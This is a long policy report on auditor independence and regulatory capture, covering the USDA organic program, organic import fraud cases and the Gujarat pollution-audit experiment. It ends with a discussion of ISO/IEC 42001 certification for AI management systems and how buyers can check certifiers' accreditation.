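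NOP also belongs to an agency whose job is to help farmers sell their products. Rawson writes that USDA regarded organic certification as a marketing program that should treat large and small farms alike. Many organic farmers disagreed, particularly about how cows should be kept. In January 2005 a newspaper described an organic dairy in Colorado whose 5,300 cows ate almost nothing but grain and went outdoors mostly for exercise. The regulations required "access to pasture" without specifying how much. The Standards Board proposed that cows should graze during the growing season, but in August NOP's staff rejected the wording as unclear and asked the Board to try again. A new pasture rule took effect in June 2010 (van Laack, 2013, *USDA OIG Reviews Implementation of Access to Pasture and Related Rules*).

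This delay of more than five years suited large dairies that kept their cows off grass. One would expect such a delay from a captured regulator, but NOP was slow at most of its work in those years, including work that large dairies did not care about.

There is better evidence that companies influenced the rules through Congress. In June 2005 an organic farmer won a court case against USDA, arguing that parts of its regulations were more lenient than the 1990 law allowed. Among other things, the court ruled against using synthetic ingredients in processing food labeled organic. Many manufacturers feared that they would have to withdraw products, and the Organic Trade Association asked Congress to change the law. By late October, congressional negotiators had added a provision to a spending bill that largely preserved the old regulations. The companies lobbied openly and consumer groups publicly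 opposed them, but getting the law changed to fit rules they already liked still comes close to capture of the rule-maker.

Industry sometimes opposed weaker rules. In February 2003 Congress relaxed the requirement that organic livestock eat only organic feed. Some large food processors had already spent money on complying, and they joined the wider organic industry in opposing the change. Congress reversed it in April.

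The Cornucopia Institute, an organic farming watchdog, made the most direct accusations against USDA. In *New Management at USDA Reforms, Strengthens National Organic Program* (2010), it wrote of scandals and complaints about the department's "cozy relationship with agribusiness interests and lobbyists". It also mentioned underfunding, which would have produced many of the same failures without any improper influence. The institute said the 2010 audit confirmed that enforcement had been inadequate. The audit did support this, but its summary does not attribute the delays to pressure from companies.

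Cornucopia later complained that corporate influence, conflicts of interest and illegal appointments had affected decisions at the Standards Board. The Inspector General responded by auditing how the Board and NOP approved substances. The audit, *National Organic Program's National List of Allowed and Prohibited Substances* (2012), made no recommendations. In *USDA Organic Audit* (2012), Cornucopia acknowledged the finding that officials had followed the approval procedures, but objected that the auditors had not examined the allegations of corruption. The finding does not rule out capture, since members with conflicts of interest can still follow the procedures. To test the allegations, auditors would need to examine who nominated each member, what financial interests the member had, and whether those interests predicted the member's votes.

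## Organic imports and grain fraud: oversight across borders

Imports make an accreditor's job harder because the farm, the certifier and the records may all be in countries where it has no staff or legal powers. A Washington Post investigation reported that by 2017, at least half of the organic corn, soybeans and coffee in the United States came from abroad (The Bullvine, *The labels said ‘organic.’*). Organic imports were worth $5.7 billion in 2024 (The Packer, *Organic import values increased to $5.7B, USDA reports*). In 2017, the National Organic Program (NOP) had 35 staff to oversee about 80 certifiers, which had more than 31,000 clients worldwide.

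### Three routes into the US market

Foreign goods can qualify for the US organic label by three routes. The National Organic Program (NOP) can accredit a certifier that works abroad and applies the US rules there. Under an equivalence arrangement, the United States accepts another country's organic standards and supervision as at least equal to its own. Under a recognition agreement, the foreign government accredits certifiers, who must apply the US rules. These agreements are for countries that have no organic standards or whose standards are not equivalent.

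| Route | Who accredits or supervises the certifier | Whose standards apply | Partners in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct accreditation | NOP | US standards | None needed |
| Equivalence arrangement | The foreign government | The exporting country's, with some exceptions | Canada, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland |
| Recognition agreement | The foreign government | US standards | India, Israel, New Zealand |

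NOP can suspend a certifier that it accredited, but not one that a foreign government oversees. In that case, it can inspect the government's system and, if the faults continue, end its agreement with that government, which also hurts honest exporters.

### OCIA's inspectors in China

Direct accreditation gives NOP the most control, but much still depends on whom the certifier sends to the farm. The Organic Crop Improvement Association (OCIA), a Nebraska non-profit founded by American farmers, was one of the main certifiers of Chinese organic food for the US market. In 2009 it had 223 clients in China, a third of all those certified there under US rules, according to the International Herald Tribune's *U.S. Concerned About Chinese Organics*.

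OCIA kept only one to three people in Nanjing. Its partner, a Chinese government body called the Organic Food Development and Certification Center (OFDC), sent its own inspectors to the farms and factories, some of them state-run. OCIA's staff in Nebraska read translations of the inspectors' reports and decided whether to grant certification. They could tell whether a report was complete, but probably not whether an inspector had been lenient with a state-run farm.

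NOP itself discovered the conflict of interest, during an on-site audit in August 2007 for the renewal of OCIA's accreditation. It identified at least ten state-managed farms or factories with a potential conflict. According to beSpacific's *National Organic Program Settles With Certifier in China*, NOP proposed in July 2008 to revoke OCIA's accreditation in China, and OCIA appealed. They settled in May 2010, nearly three years after the audit. OCIA had to stay out of China for at least a year and could return only with inspectors who had no connection to any Chinese government body. It kept its accreditation for other countries.

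Nobody showed that OCIA had certified food that wasn't organic, and OCIA said it had kept full control of certification and had never wrongly certified a Chinese product. Miles McEvoy, the head of NOP, did not know how large the ten operations were or what they produced. Independent inspectors also faced pressure. The head of another certifier's Nanjing office said local officials sometimes joined farm visits and looked for loopholes while the inspectors wrote their reports.

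OCIA had already decided in November 2009 to leave China. It could not revoke certificates without cause, so it asked its clients to surrender them or move to another accredited certifier. By June 2010 every client had done so or was under suspension for cause, according to Brownfield Ag News' *USDA/OCIA agree to pull organic certification authority in China*. OCIA later regained NOP's confidence, and in 2024 NOP gave it an award for its cooperation, including on fraud investigations.

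NOP's treatment of OFDC is harder to explain. NOP had required OCIA to avoid inspectors with any link to the Chinese government, but four years later, in April 2014, it accredited OFDC, which had employed those inspectors, as a certifier in its own right. USDA's *Certificate of Accreditation* (2014) describes OFDC as a state-owned company. Before accrediting it, NOP had found four faults, in its notices of refusal, mediation, appeals and fees for residue tests. None of them concerned how OFDC would handle farms that the state also ran. Government ownership does not disqualify a certifier, and state agencies certify farms in the United States.

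OFDC's later problems were more ordinary. NOP found 15 new faults in July 2015, took ten months to issue a formal notice, and accepted OFDC's written corrections in November 2016. When its auditors returned in June 2018, they found six of the old faults and seven new ones. OFDC's inspectors relied on logs that clients had drawn up instead of checking invoices and shipping documents. In June 2019, nearly four years after the 2015 audit, USDA's *Administrator's Decision* (2019) rejected OFDC's appeal against a one-year suspension. OFDC, which had 36 clients at the time, still had 30 days to request a hearing.

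Some of this delay comes from the appeals process. According to USDA's *Oversight Update*, a certifier keeps its accreditation and can go on certifying until any hearing before an administrative law judge is over. In February 2022 NOP proposed to suspend the Texas Department of Agriculture's organic certification program. USDA rejected the department's appeal that August, but the hearing did not take place until early 2024. The process protects certifiers from an accreditor's mistakes. A long appeal is not needed to protect a certifier's clients, because if the certifier loses its accreditation, they have 60 days to apply to another and stay certified in the meantime.

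### The 2017 audit

The USDA Office of Inspector General, which had criticised NOP's enforcement in earlier audits, began auditing organic imports in 2016. Its auditors examined all five equivalence arrangements and all three recognition agreements, and visited seven US ports of entry. They finished their fieldwork in April 2017 and published four findings and nine recommendations that September.

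The auditors could not tell whether the equivalence decisions were justified. For one partner, a side-by-side comparison with the US rules found 68 procedural and 28 technical differences, but the letter establishing the arrangement set only two conditions, on wine and on animals treated with antibiotics. Another partner's rules had 34 differences, and the letter set one condition. Standards can differ and still be equivalent, and officials at the National Organic Program (NOP) said they had resolved the differences in meetings and phone calls. But even NOP's internal papers did not show the outcome for each difference.

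The US Trade Representative led these negotiations, while NOP supplied technical advice. NOP officials acknowledged that markets and political mandates could influence the talks. That creates a risk of capture, because a trade negotiator may want an agreement for reasons unrelated to farming practices. The auditors did not allege improper influence, but without a record of how the negotiators settled each difference, an outsider could not rule it out.

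The auditors found that nobody at the ports systematically checked import certificates, in which a certifier vouches for a particular shipment. NOP had introduced the certificates in 2012 for goods from equivalence partners, but it had no authority at the ports. Customs and Border Protection, which did, said it had little capacity for extra work and no authority to review organic imports. Trade data did not distinguish most organic goods from ordinary ones, because only 40 of more than 21,800 customs codes were for organic products.

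Imported food could also lose its organic status at the port. If inspectors found pests, the owner could re-export the shipment, destroy it or have it treated with the same chemicals as ordinary produce. USDA had no reliable way to stop the owner from selling treated food as organic, a problem its own plant-health officials had raised in 2015.

Four of the nine recommendations dealt with publishing how negotiators resolved differences in standards and with checking import certificates. Three concerned fumigated goods, and the last two called for a firm schedule of visits to partner countries and reports to managers on late visits. The Agricultural Marketing Service, NOP's parent agency, accepted all nine and expected to finish most of the work by July 2018. On customs, it promised less than the auditors had asked for. It would write a report on how the two agencies could cooperate, and sign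 a formal agreement only if both found it practical.

### India loses its recognition

The Inspector General also found that NOP was late with its on-site audits of all three countries with recognition agreements. NOP's own rules required these audits every two years. NOP blamed its travel budget and a shortage of auditors, among other things. In India, one of the three countries, the Agricultural and Processed Food Products Export Development Authority (APEDA) accredited certifiers to apply the US rules, so a late audit meant that NOP was relying on APEDA's supervision without checking it.

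The United States ended its recognition of India's system in July 2021. Exporters could then no longer use a certificate from a certifier accredited only by APEDA to export organic products to the United States. They needed a certifier accredited by USDA.

This was less drastic than what the Forest Stewardship Council's accreditor did in Myanmar, where most clients temporarily lost their certificates. Indian exporters could still enter the US market, and NOP gained direct power over the certifiers. It also took on much of the work it had left to APEDA. In March 2022 NOP issued a directive to certifiers operating in India, and in March and October 2023 its auditors visited to check whether certifiers and their clients were complying.

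### Ordinary soybeans with organic papers

In late 2016, while the Inspector General's audit was still under way, a ship called the Four Diamond brought 16,250 metric tons of soybeans to California. USDA's *Revocation of Certification* (2017) explains how the beans came to be documented as organic. Hakan Organics, a trading company in Dubai, had bought them from four exporters in Ukraine, where the beans were fumigated with a pesticide that US organic rules prohibit. The company shipped them to Turkey and combined them into one cargo. A related Turkish company, Beyaz Agro, then asked its certifier, Kiwa-BCS, for documents confirming that the cargo was organic.

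| | What Kiwa-BCS saw | What other records showed |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Two certificates for organic soybeans from Russia, issued by another certifier, bio.Inspecta | Four plant-health certificates from Ukraine |
| Description | Invoices and shipping papers for organic soybeans | The importer's copies listed "non-GMO soybeans" |
| Treatment | Nothing about fumigation | Fumigation with aluminium phosphide in Ukraine |

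Kiwa-BCS issued the documents three days after the application. Comparing volumes, as FSC's accreditor does for wood, would not have revealed the fraud, because the Russian certificates covered more than 26,000 tons, more than enough to account for the cargo. The Turkish plant-health certificate would have been more useful, since it referred back to the four from Ukraine. Beyaz Agro had left it out, but Kiwa-BCS could have asked for it. USDA blamed Beyaz Agro for supplying false information and did not fault Kiwa-BCS in its letter.

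People outside the certification system brought the fraud to light. NOP began investigating after complaints about grain from Turkey, and in March 2017 its staff visited the importer, Agropex, and found the altered papers. Separately, an industry expert gave shipping records to the Washington Post, whose reporters traced the beans to Ukraine. On 28 April, NOP proposed revoking Beyaz Agro's certificate. The company's chief executive, Goksal Beyaz, admitted in May that it had exported conventional, fumigated beans, and the revocation took effect on 1 June.

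Officials first sampled the beans four months after the ship arrived, and only after the Post had begun making calls. By then, about 21 million of the 36 million pounds had gone to customers, including farms and mills.

Two potential buyers had been more careful with other cargoes. Perdue Agribusiness refused a shipment of corn from Hakan Organics because it could not confirm the paperwork, and DFI Organics rejected a separate cargo of Romanian corn. Industry officials told the Post that the seller kept offering it to other customers. The US rule on disclosing earlier refusals covers certifiers' decisions, not a customer's refusal of a shipment.

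Trade figures had also given reason for suspicion. US imports of organic corn from Turkey rose from 15,000 metric tons in 2014 to more than 399,000 in 2016, although converting a farm to organic production can take three years. McEvoy himself asked a meeting of farmers where all this production had come from. An accreditor with good data could have investigated this increase before anyone complained about a particular ship.

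Prosecutors took much longer to act than NOP did. In January 2023 a court unsealed an indictment against Hakan Agro, Hakan Organics and three people, including Beyaz. The Department of Justice's *Multinational Corporation and Several Individuals Charged with Multimillion-Dollar Organic Grain Fraud Scheme* describes five shipments between late 2015 and early 2017. In one of them, the defendants allegedly bought corn for $168 a ton and sold it as organic for $247. These are allegations, and the department's *United States v. Hakan Adro DMCC, et al*, updated in April 2024, lists no verdict.

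The Post also compared certifiers' pesticide tests on Chinese farms. Ceres, a German certifier, found more than traces of pesticide in 37% of 232 samples. Ecocert, a French one, found residues in about 1% of 360 samples in 2015, and in 8% the next year after slightly changing its criteria. Ceres mostly tested leaves, which are more likely to show pesticide use, and the two may have set different thresholds, so the difference doesn't prove that Ecocert was lenient. But it did create an opportunity for auditor shopping, because a farm that used pesticides would have had reason to prefer the certifier whose tests found less.

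### Randy Constant's organic fields

The same kind of fraud could happen without any foreign paperwork. Randy Constant, a Missouri farmer and grain dealer, had certified organic fields in Missouri and Nebraska. From 2010 to 2017 he told customers that the grain he sold came from those fields. According to Legal Newsline's *Owner of Northeast Iowa Organic Grain Brokerage Pleads Guilty to Fraudulent Sales*, he had bought some of it from other growers, mixed organic with ordinary grain, and sold crops from certified fields that had been sprayed with unauthorised substances.

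Constant pleaded guilty to wire fraud in December 2018. The Department of Justice's *Owner of Northeast Iowa Organic Grain Brokerage Pleads Guilty to Fraudulent Sales* (2018) reports that the scheme involved at least $142 million in grain sales, most of them fraudulent. In August 2019 a judge sentenced him to more than ten years in prison. The department's *Field of Schemes Fraud Results in Over a Decade in Federal Prison* (2019) reports that three Nebraska farmers who had supplied him also received prison sentences.

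An annual field inspection alone is a poor defence against this kind of fraud. Suppose a farmer has 1,000 certified acres that can each produce at most 100 bushels of corn, and sells 400,000 bushels as organic. The inspector may find healthy organic corn on every acre. The fraud becomes visible only when someone compares the sales with the 100,000 bushels the land could have grown. Constant made many of his sales through a brokerage he owned in Iowa, so that comparison would have required the brokerage's records as well as the farm's.

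An inspector who visits at the wrong time could also miss the spraying of certified fields. Residue tests and unannounced visits are more useful for detecting spraying than a check of the accounts is.

### The Strengthening Organic Enforcement rule

Congress ordered tighter control of organic imports in 2018. USDA published its main response, *National Organic Program (NOP); Strengthening Organic Enforcement*, in January 2023, and the rule has applied since 19 March 2024. Every organic shipment to the United States now needs an electronic import certificate, which an authorised certifier creates in a USDA database. The importer enters the certificate's number in the customs system, so NOP can compare what the certifier approved with what arrived.

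The new rule requires more businesses along the supply chain to be certified, including many importers and brokers that do not physically handle or label organic products. The previous rules exempted them, according to older USDA guidance, so a dealer could arrange the sale of an entire shipload without facing an organic inspector.

Certifiers must also make some of their inspections unannounced. At inspections they must trace products back through the records and check whether a client produced or bought enough organic goods to account for its sales. These checks would have been a serious obstacle for Constant. The soybean fraud would still have been possible, because Kiwa-BCS was a genuine certifier that issued genuine documents on the basis of false ones. Under the new system, it could have issued an electronic certificate in the same way. Preventing a similar fraud depends on whether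 certifiers now question each other about unusual cargoes.

Pratum Farm, in Oregon, thought the rule was too lenient in another respect. Its *Complaint for Relief Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2023) argued that the law requires a certifier to inspect every organic farm each year, whereas the rule allows "spot checks" for groups of growers that share a certificate. Spot checks make certification affordable for very small farms, but they leave more of the checking to the group's own managers, who may know as little about members' sales as some of FSC's group managers in Vietnam did.

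### Results in 2025 and 2026

NOP phased in the new requirements. For the first six months it concentrated on advice and warning letters to uncertified importers, and on 19 September 2024 it ended its remaining leniency, according to Purdy (2025), in *National Organic Standards Board Spring 2025 Meeting*. The Cornucopia Institute's notes from that meeting record that NOP had judged 85% of imports compliant the previous fall. Tucker, the head of NOP, said in Non-GMO Report's *Organic farmers, certifiers express concerns about USDA Strengthening Organic Enforcement rule* (2025) that up to 95% of import certificates were valid by February 2025.

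Those percentages show that importers learned to use the system. They are weak evidence of how much of the food was organic, since a valid certificate can be based on false documents. But the certificates give NOP far better data than it had in 2017. More than 3,500 now arrive each week, according to a USDA update in The Gilmer Mirror's *Organic Insider* (2026), and the number of customs codes for organic products has grown from 40 to more than 200. NOP uses the data to find unusually large shipments and products from countries that do not normally export them. A jump like the one in Turkish corn should now be visible within weeks.

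From January to June 2026, NOP and customs blocked more than 417 metric tons of goods worth over $8.3 million, including soybean meal, flour, mangos, herbs and spices. In all of 2023, they had stopped 32 shipments worth about $85,000. Enforcement has increased, but the Four Diamond alone carried almost 40 times as much as they blocked in those six months. The blocked goods were worth about $20,000 a ton on average, so most of the value was probably in products such as herbs and spices, not bulk grain. Fraudulent grain may have become rarer, or it may be arriving with convincing certificates.

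NOP has some ways to tell organic grain from ordinary grain. In August 2023 it arranged for federal grain inspectors to take samples up to 80 times over a year, mainly from large exporters in regions where it saw a high risk of fraud. Tests on a dozen containers of soybean meal in Baltimore that year found no prohibited substances. Clean results are reassuring about pesticides, but they don't prove that grain is organic, because ordinary grain can also be free of residues.

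NOP has also been checking whether whole countries produce enough to account for their exports. In 2025 the United States imported $552 million of organic beef from Uruguay and $276 million from Australia. NOP's staff visited farms and slaughterhouses in both countries and reviewed two Australian certifiers. They found no major violations and concluded that Uruguay had enough organic cattle to supply its exports to the United States. They also found weaknesses in how certifiers tracked animals, and held a webinar to tell all certifiers about them.

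In March 2023, the USDA Inspector General began reviewing how the Agricultural Marketing Service would judge whether the new rule worked. According to USDA's summary, the resulting report describes the service's controls, such as import certificates and cooperation with customs. It was an informational report, so it offers weaker evidence than the 2017 audit, for which auditors visited ports.

The new system also needs people to follow up on what the data show. The Organic Trade Association (2025) wrote to USDA that the rule had greatly expanded NOP's responsibilities. According to Non-GMO Report's *Washington Developments Affecting Organic Agriculture*, keeping NOP's core regulatory work going with fewer staff has become an immediate priority. In 2017, NOP gave staff shortages as one reason for its late visits to foreign governments. Someone still has to visit the farm after a computer flags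 a suspicious cargo, and overseas trips are easy to postpone when an office is short-staffed.

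## A field experiment on who chooses and pays the auditor

Clients chose and paid the certifiers in nearly all the forest, fishery and organic cases, so these cases provide little evidence on whether certifiers such as SGS and DNV would have missed less if somebody else had hired them. A better test would take the choice of auditor away from a random selection of clients and leave it with the others. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, did this with pollution audits of industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat.

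### Cheap audits in Gujarat

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat went to court over industrial waste in an irrigation canal. The state's High Court responded by requiring heavily polluting plants to have outside audits as well as government inspections, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) by 3ie, a funder of evaluations that helped pay for the experiment. An auditor spent about a day at the plant in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

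Each plant chose its auditor and paid about 24,000 rupees on average, then roughly $480, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors probably skipped some measurements. Under rules that looked strict, an audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, an audit firm had to leave a plant after three years, and the Board could strike off firms that filed false reports. But the Board trusted the reports so little that its review of them was mostly a formality.

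### Four changes at once

The researchers worked with the Board in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They listed 633 plants and randomly chose half of them in each region for a new system. After they removed plants that turned out not to need an audit, 473 were left: 233 in the treatment group and 240 in the control group. Most were textile factories. The control plants went on hiring their own auditors. The treatment plants had a different system for two years, 2009 and 2010:

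- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund raised for the study paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings at the same points in the plant, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that this might happen, but the visits were unannounced.
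- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

### How repeat measurements exposed false reports

A single mismatch between two readings proves little. If an auditor reports 140 milligrams of dust per cubic metre of chimney gas, just under the legal limit of 150, and a college measures 210 ten days later, the plant may simply have had a dirtier day. But if daily variation were the only cause of such mismatches, the second reading would be lower about as often as it was higher, and the auditors' readings would be unlikely to cluster just below the limit.

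Towards the end of the second year, the colleges took repeat measurements in both groups. The researchers did not warn the control plants' auditors, and they kept the results for those plants from the Board. Auditors had reported 93% of the control plants as within the dust limit, but the colleges found 59% of them above it.

| | Control group | Treatment group |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
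| Colleges' dust readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants: how much more often auditors reported compliance than colleges found it | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The colleges' readings didn't cluster below the limit as the auditors' did. They would have if plants had cleaned up just enough to comply, or if the regulator had set the limit at a level most plants already met. Plants knew the audit date in advance and could have run their filters that day, but this can't explain most of the gap between the auditors' and the colleges' readings, because treatment plants also knew the date and the gap there was much smaller.

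False reports of compliance fell by about 80% under the new system, but auditors in the treatment group still reported too many dust readings just below the limit.

Some audit firms worked in both groups, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. The same firms reported readings as compliant 18 percentage points less often at treatment plants than at control plants, so the new system did not simply attract more honest firms. This weakens the case for accreditors solving the problem by removing bad certifiers, because many of these firms could evidently measure pollution properly when they had reason to.

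### Cleaner plants, but mostly the dirtiest ones

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution in both groups again and found that it was, on average, 0.21 standard deviations lower at the treatment plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network behind the study, gives the reduction as 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

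The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the improvement came from plants far above those limits. Those plants were the most likely to be penalized if an auditor reported honestly. The Board threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit.

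The emissions result is less certain than the one on false reports, since it depends partly on a few control plants with very high readings. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They believed the high readings were genuine, because those plants had a history of violations.

### Which change deserves the credit

The treatment plants no longer chose or paid their auditors, who also earned more and faced checks. Because these four changes were made together, the experiment cannot show what any one of them would have achieved alone. Testing every combination would have required 16 groups of about 30 plants each, too few per group for reliable results.

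When accuracy pay began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported at treatment plants jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation, while the control group showed no similar jump. The timing suggests that the bonus helped, although something else could have changed then. Weaker evidence suggests that the repeat measurements helped too, because auditors reported more accurately at control plants after a college had recently checked one of their clients. Higher pay is unlikely to have worked alone, because an auditor could have taken the extra money and still invented the readings.

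Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depended on the others to work. If plants could still choose their auditors, those known for leniency would win business even with some checking. A plant could also bribe an assigned auditor if nobody checked the audits. This argument is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. The Rainforest Foundation's 2002 plan for FSC also combined assigned assessors with outside checks. The Gujarat experiment gives much less support to a reform that only reroutes the client's payment.

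### Payment without much choice

Research on audits of working conditions comes closer to isolating the effect of who pays. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. One large company carried out all the audits, checking whether factories that made clothes, toys, electronics and other goods followed codes of conduct. The brands that bought the goods nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay. The study compared audits of the same factory under different conditions.

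The average audit recorded 6.5 violations. When the factory or its agent, rather than the brand, paid for the audit, auditors recorded 8% fewer, or about 0.6 per audit. They recorded 4% fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before. Teams whose best-trained member had taken seven more courses recorded about one more violation on average, a bigger difference than the one associated with who paid.

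Nobody assigned payment at random, so brands might have asked factories to pay when they expected fewer problems, although the researchers' interviews suggested otherwise. No second team repeated the audits, so a lower count could mean that there were fewer violations to find. The study also provides little evidence about auditor shopping, because one company did all the audits and the factories probably seldom chose it. The 8% is therefore best read as a rough estimate of the effect of payment when the client has little control over who audits it. It can't be compared directly with the 80% in Gujarat, which measures false reports of compliance instead of recorded violations.

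### Choice without much else

Italian mayors used to choose the auditors of their municipal budgets, but a 2011 reform replaced this with a random draw. Municipalities switched between 2012 and 2015, as their auditors' terms ran out, so *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) could compare those that switched early with those still waiting.

After the switch, municipalities spent 9% more on repaying debt and increased their budget surpluses by 8%, mainly by collecting more property tax. The effects were stronger where the outgoing auditor had been in a first term and could still be reappointed. This is good but indirect evidence that auditors are lenient with people who can rehire them.

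The reform also ended reappointment, set minimum experience requirements and brought many new auditors into the pool, so it did not isolate the effect of who chooses the auditor. The study measured the municipalities' finances, not whether the audits were accurate. In 2019, large municipalities regained the right to choose the head of their audit committee.

### What Gujarat kept

The Board's leaders approved the new system in 2012, but the High Court also had to agree, and the changes took effect only in January 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random. Plants still pay for their audits, but at a fixed price, according to J-PAL.

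The Board left out the repeat measurements. It had planned to have academic experts recheck auditors' work, but 3ie found that by 2019 officials were still only reading the reports. 3ie suggests that the Board may have lacked staff or money, or existing auditors may have opposed the checks. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, held consultations on similar schemes but made no changes.

India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), later examined 26 of Gujarat's audit reports from 2017 to 2019. Only six estimated the plant's total air emissions, and five of those got the calculation wrong, according to *Other important issues*, a chapter of the CAG's 2022 report on air pollution. Some air readings did not match the Board's inspections or the plants' continuous monitors. The CAG did not establish which figures were right, though repeat measurements soon after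 each audit could have helped settle this. The audit reports were not public, so outsiders could not look for readings clustered below the limit. Nobody seems to have published a study of whether the statewide system is as accurate as the experimental one.

India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules for environmental auditors. According to an extract on the website TaxTMI, auditors will be assigned to projects at random. However, Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies can also hire their own auditors to check their compliance, and that the rules leave fees to later guidelines.

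### How much applies to AI

Some claims about AI are as easy to recheck as a dust reading. Suppose an auditor reports that Larkfield's hypothetical hiring software shortlists equal shares of equally qualified men and women. A second team could run the same version on the same applications and should get almost the same result. This would be a better check than the one in Gujarat, because a plant's emissions change from day to day, while Larkfield can keep an exact copy of its software.

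Other claims depend on judgement, such as whether Larkfield handles complaints adequately or whether a powerful model is safe enough to release. If two competent teams disagree, there may be no measurement that shows who is right. Fishery scores had the same problem. Paying auditors for accuracy could even do harm here, because it would reward them for guessing what the second team will conclude.

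Random assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all certified to do much the same work, and Italy had more than 20,000 municipal auditors. If only three firms can test the most advanced AI models and one of them has advised the developer, only two are left to draw from, and the developer will soon be assigned each of them again. Rotating auditors every year could also waste much of what they learn about a complicated client. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. They add that auditors with few competitors have more reputation to protect, but that recent American experience shows this isn't enough without regulatory oversight.

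The Italian results suggest that a shortage of auditors may be a bigger obstacle than the lack of exact measurements. Random assignment made a difference in Italy even though municipal auditors also advise and make judgements, and a second team can't recheck their work as easily as a pollution reading.

Assigning auditors didn't noticeably drive plants away in Gujarat. About 70% of plants in the treatment group submitted an audit report each year, much the same share as in the control group. But the law required those audits, and the Board could close a plant that failed to submit one. A voluntary AI scheme that assigned auditors would risk losing clients, the same risk that worried FSC.

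## Voluntary AI certificates and the Delve allegations

Companies can already buy certificates for how they handle AI. Most are voluntary, and the client chooses and pays the certifier, just as the control plants in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors. The best-known certificates follow ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023 for how organisations manage the AI they develop or use.

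### What a 42001 certificate shows

A company that wants a certificate first decides which of its activities and AI systems to include. It must then write an AI policy, put people in charge of carrying it out, and assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people outside the company. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality and what to tell users, and the company must justify any it leaves out. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year.

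The standard lets each company set most of its own limits. Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical maker of hiring software, decides to release a new version if it shortlists equally qualified men and women at rates no more than ten percentage points apart. Its test finds a gap of eight points, a manager approves the result, and the product goes on sale. A competitor sets its limit at two points and meets it. An auditor may question Larkfield's choice, but 42001 doesn't specify a maximum gap, so both companies can earn the same certificate.

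The certificate therefore doesn't show that a particular model is safe. The auditors can rely on Larkfield's test records without running the software themselves. Larkfield could leave its riskiest product out of the certificate's scope. If it releases a new version every month, about a dozen will come out between annual audits. A buyer does learn that outside auditors found a working system for testing products and recording the results.

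ISO/IEC 42006 (2025), the companion standard for certifiers, mainly adds requirements on what auditors need to know about AI and how long an audit should take. Certifiers were interested well before it appeared. DNV's American arm applied for 42001 accreditation in February 2024 and withdrew that November, according to ANAB, the American accreditor that also reviewed the US organic program. ANAB gives the reason only as "voluntary", and DNV may have preferred an accreditor elsewhere. But an accreditor that approved a certifier for 42001 at that time had no finished standard for judging AI auditors.

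### How to check a certifier

A certifier's accreditation covers only the standards named in its scope. IAS (2026), a Californian accreditor, accredited the certifier Thoropass from 17 August 2026 for only ISO/IEC 27001, the information security management standard. If a certifier with only that accreditation issued an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the certificate would be unaccredited, however good the audit.

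A buyer should therefore look up the certifier on the accreditor's website and check that its current scope includes 42001. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2022) for Schellman, a certifier in Florida, also lists only information security, but it predates 42001, so Schellman may have added AI since.

American certifiers can apply to ANAB, IAS or a foreign accreditor, as Schellman did in Britain. A certifier that dislikes its accreditor's findings can try another, which is much harder in the EU, where each country has a single national accreditor.

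Accreditors' lists of suspended and withdrawn certifiers are worth checking, but they give little explanation. ANAB lists SGS as suspended for two aerospace standards from August to November 2024 and gives the reason as "voluntary". It gives the same reason for Ernst & Young CertifyPoint losing its whole accreditation in February 2026. These may have been ordinary business decisions, but SGS also voluntarily stopped taking new forest clients in 2008, after several critical audits.

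These lists cover certifiers, so the number of 42001 certificates can't be worked out from them. A full count would be difficult because a certifier without an accreditor has nobody to report its certificates to. ISO does not certify companies or license certifiers, and an unaccredited firm can sell a 42001 certificate that looks much like any other. The certificate may even name an accreditor that no other accreditor has ever examined.

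Accreditation doesn't rule out worthless certificates either. In Dubai, two undercover journalists from the newspaper XPRESS posed as directors of a non-existent electrical firm and bought a quality-management certificate from an accredited certifier. XPRESS published the story on 16 February, and Dubai's accreditor withdrew the certifier's accreditation on 9 May, according to Gulf News' *DAC withdraws accreditation, leaving fate of nearly 1,500 certificates hanging in balance*. The accreditor acted within twelve weeks, faster than in most of the forest and organic cases, but only after journalists had exposed the problem.

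### Recognition across borders

Suppose a Japanese employer receives Larkfield's certificate, which was issued by an American certifier. The employer has probably never heard of the certifier's American accreditor. Under mutual recognition, accreditors that have passed peer evaluation agree to treat each other's accreditations as equivalent, so the employer can rely on the American accreditor much as it would on Japan's own.

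An accreditor is recognized only for particular kinds of work. It may have passed an evaluation for accrediting laboratories but not for accrediting management-system certifiers, so the buyer has to check the accreditor's scope as well as the certifier's.

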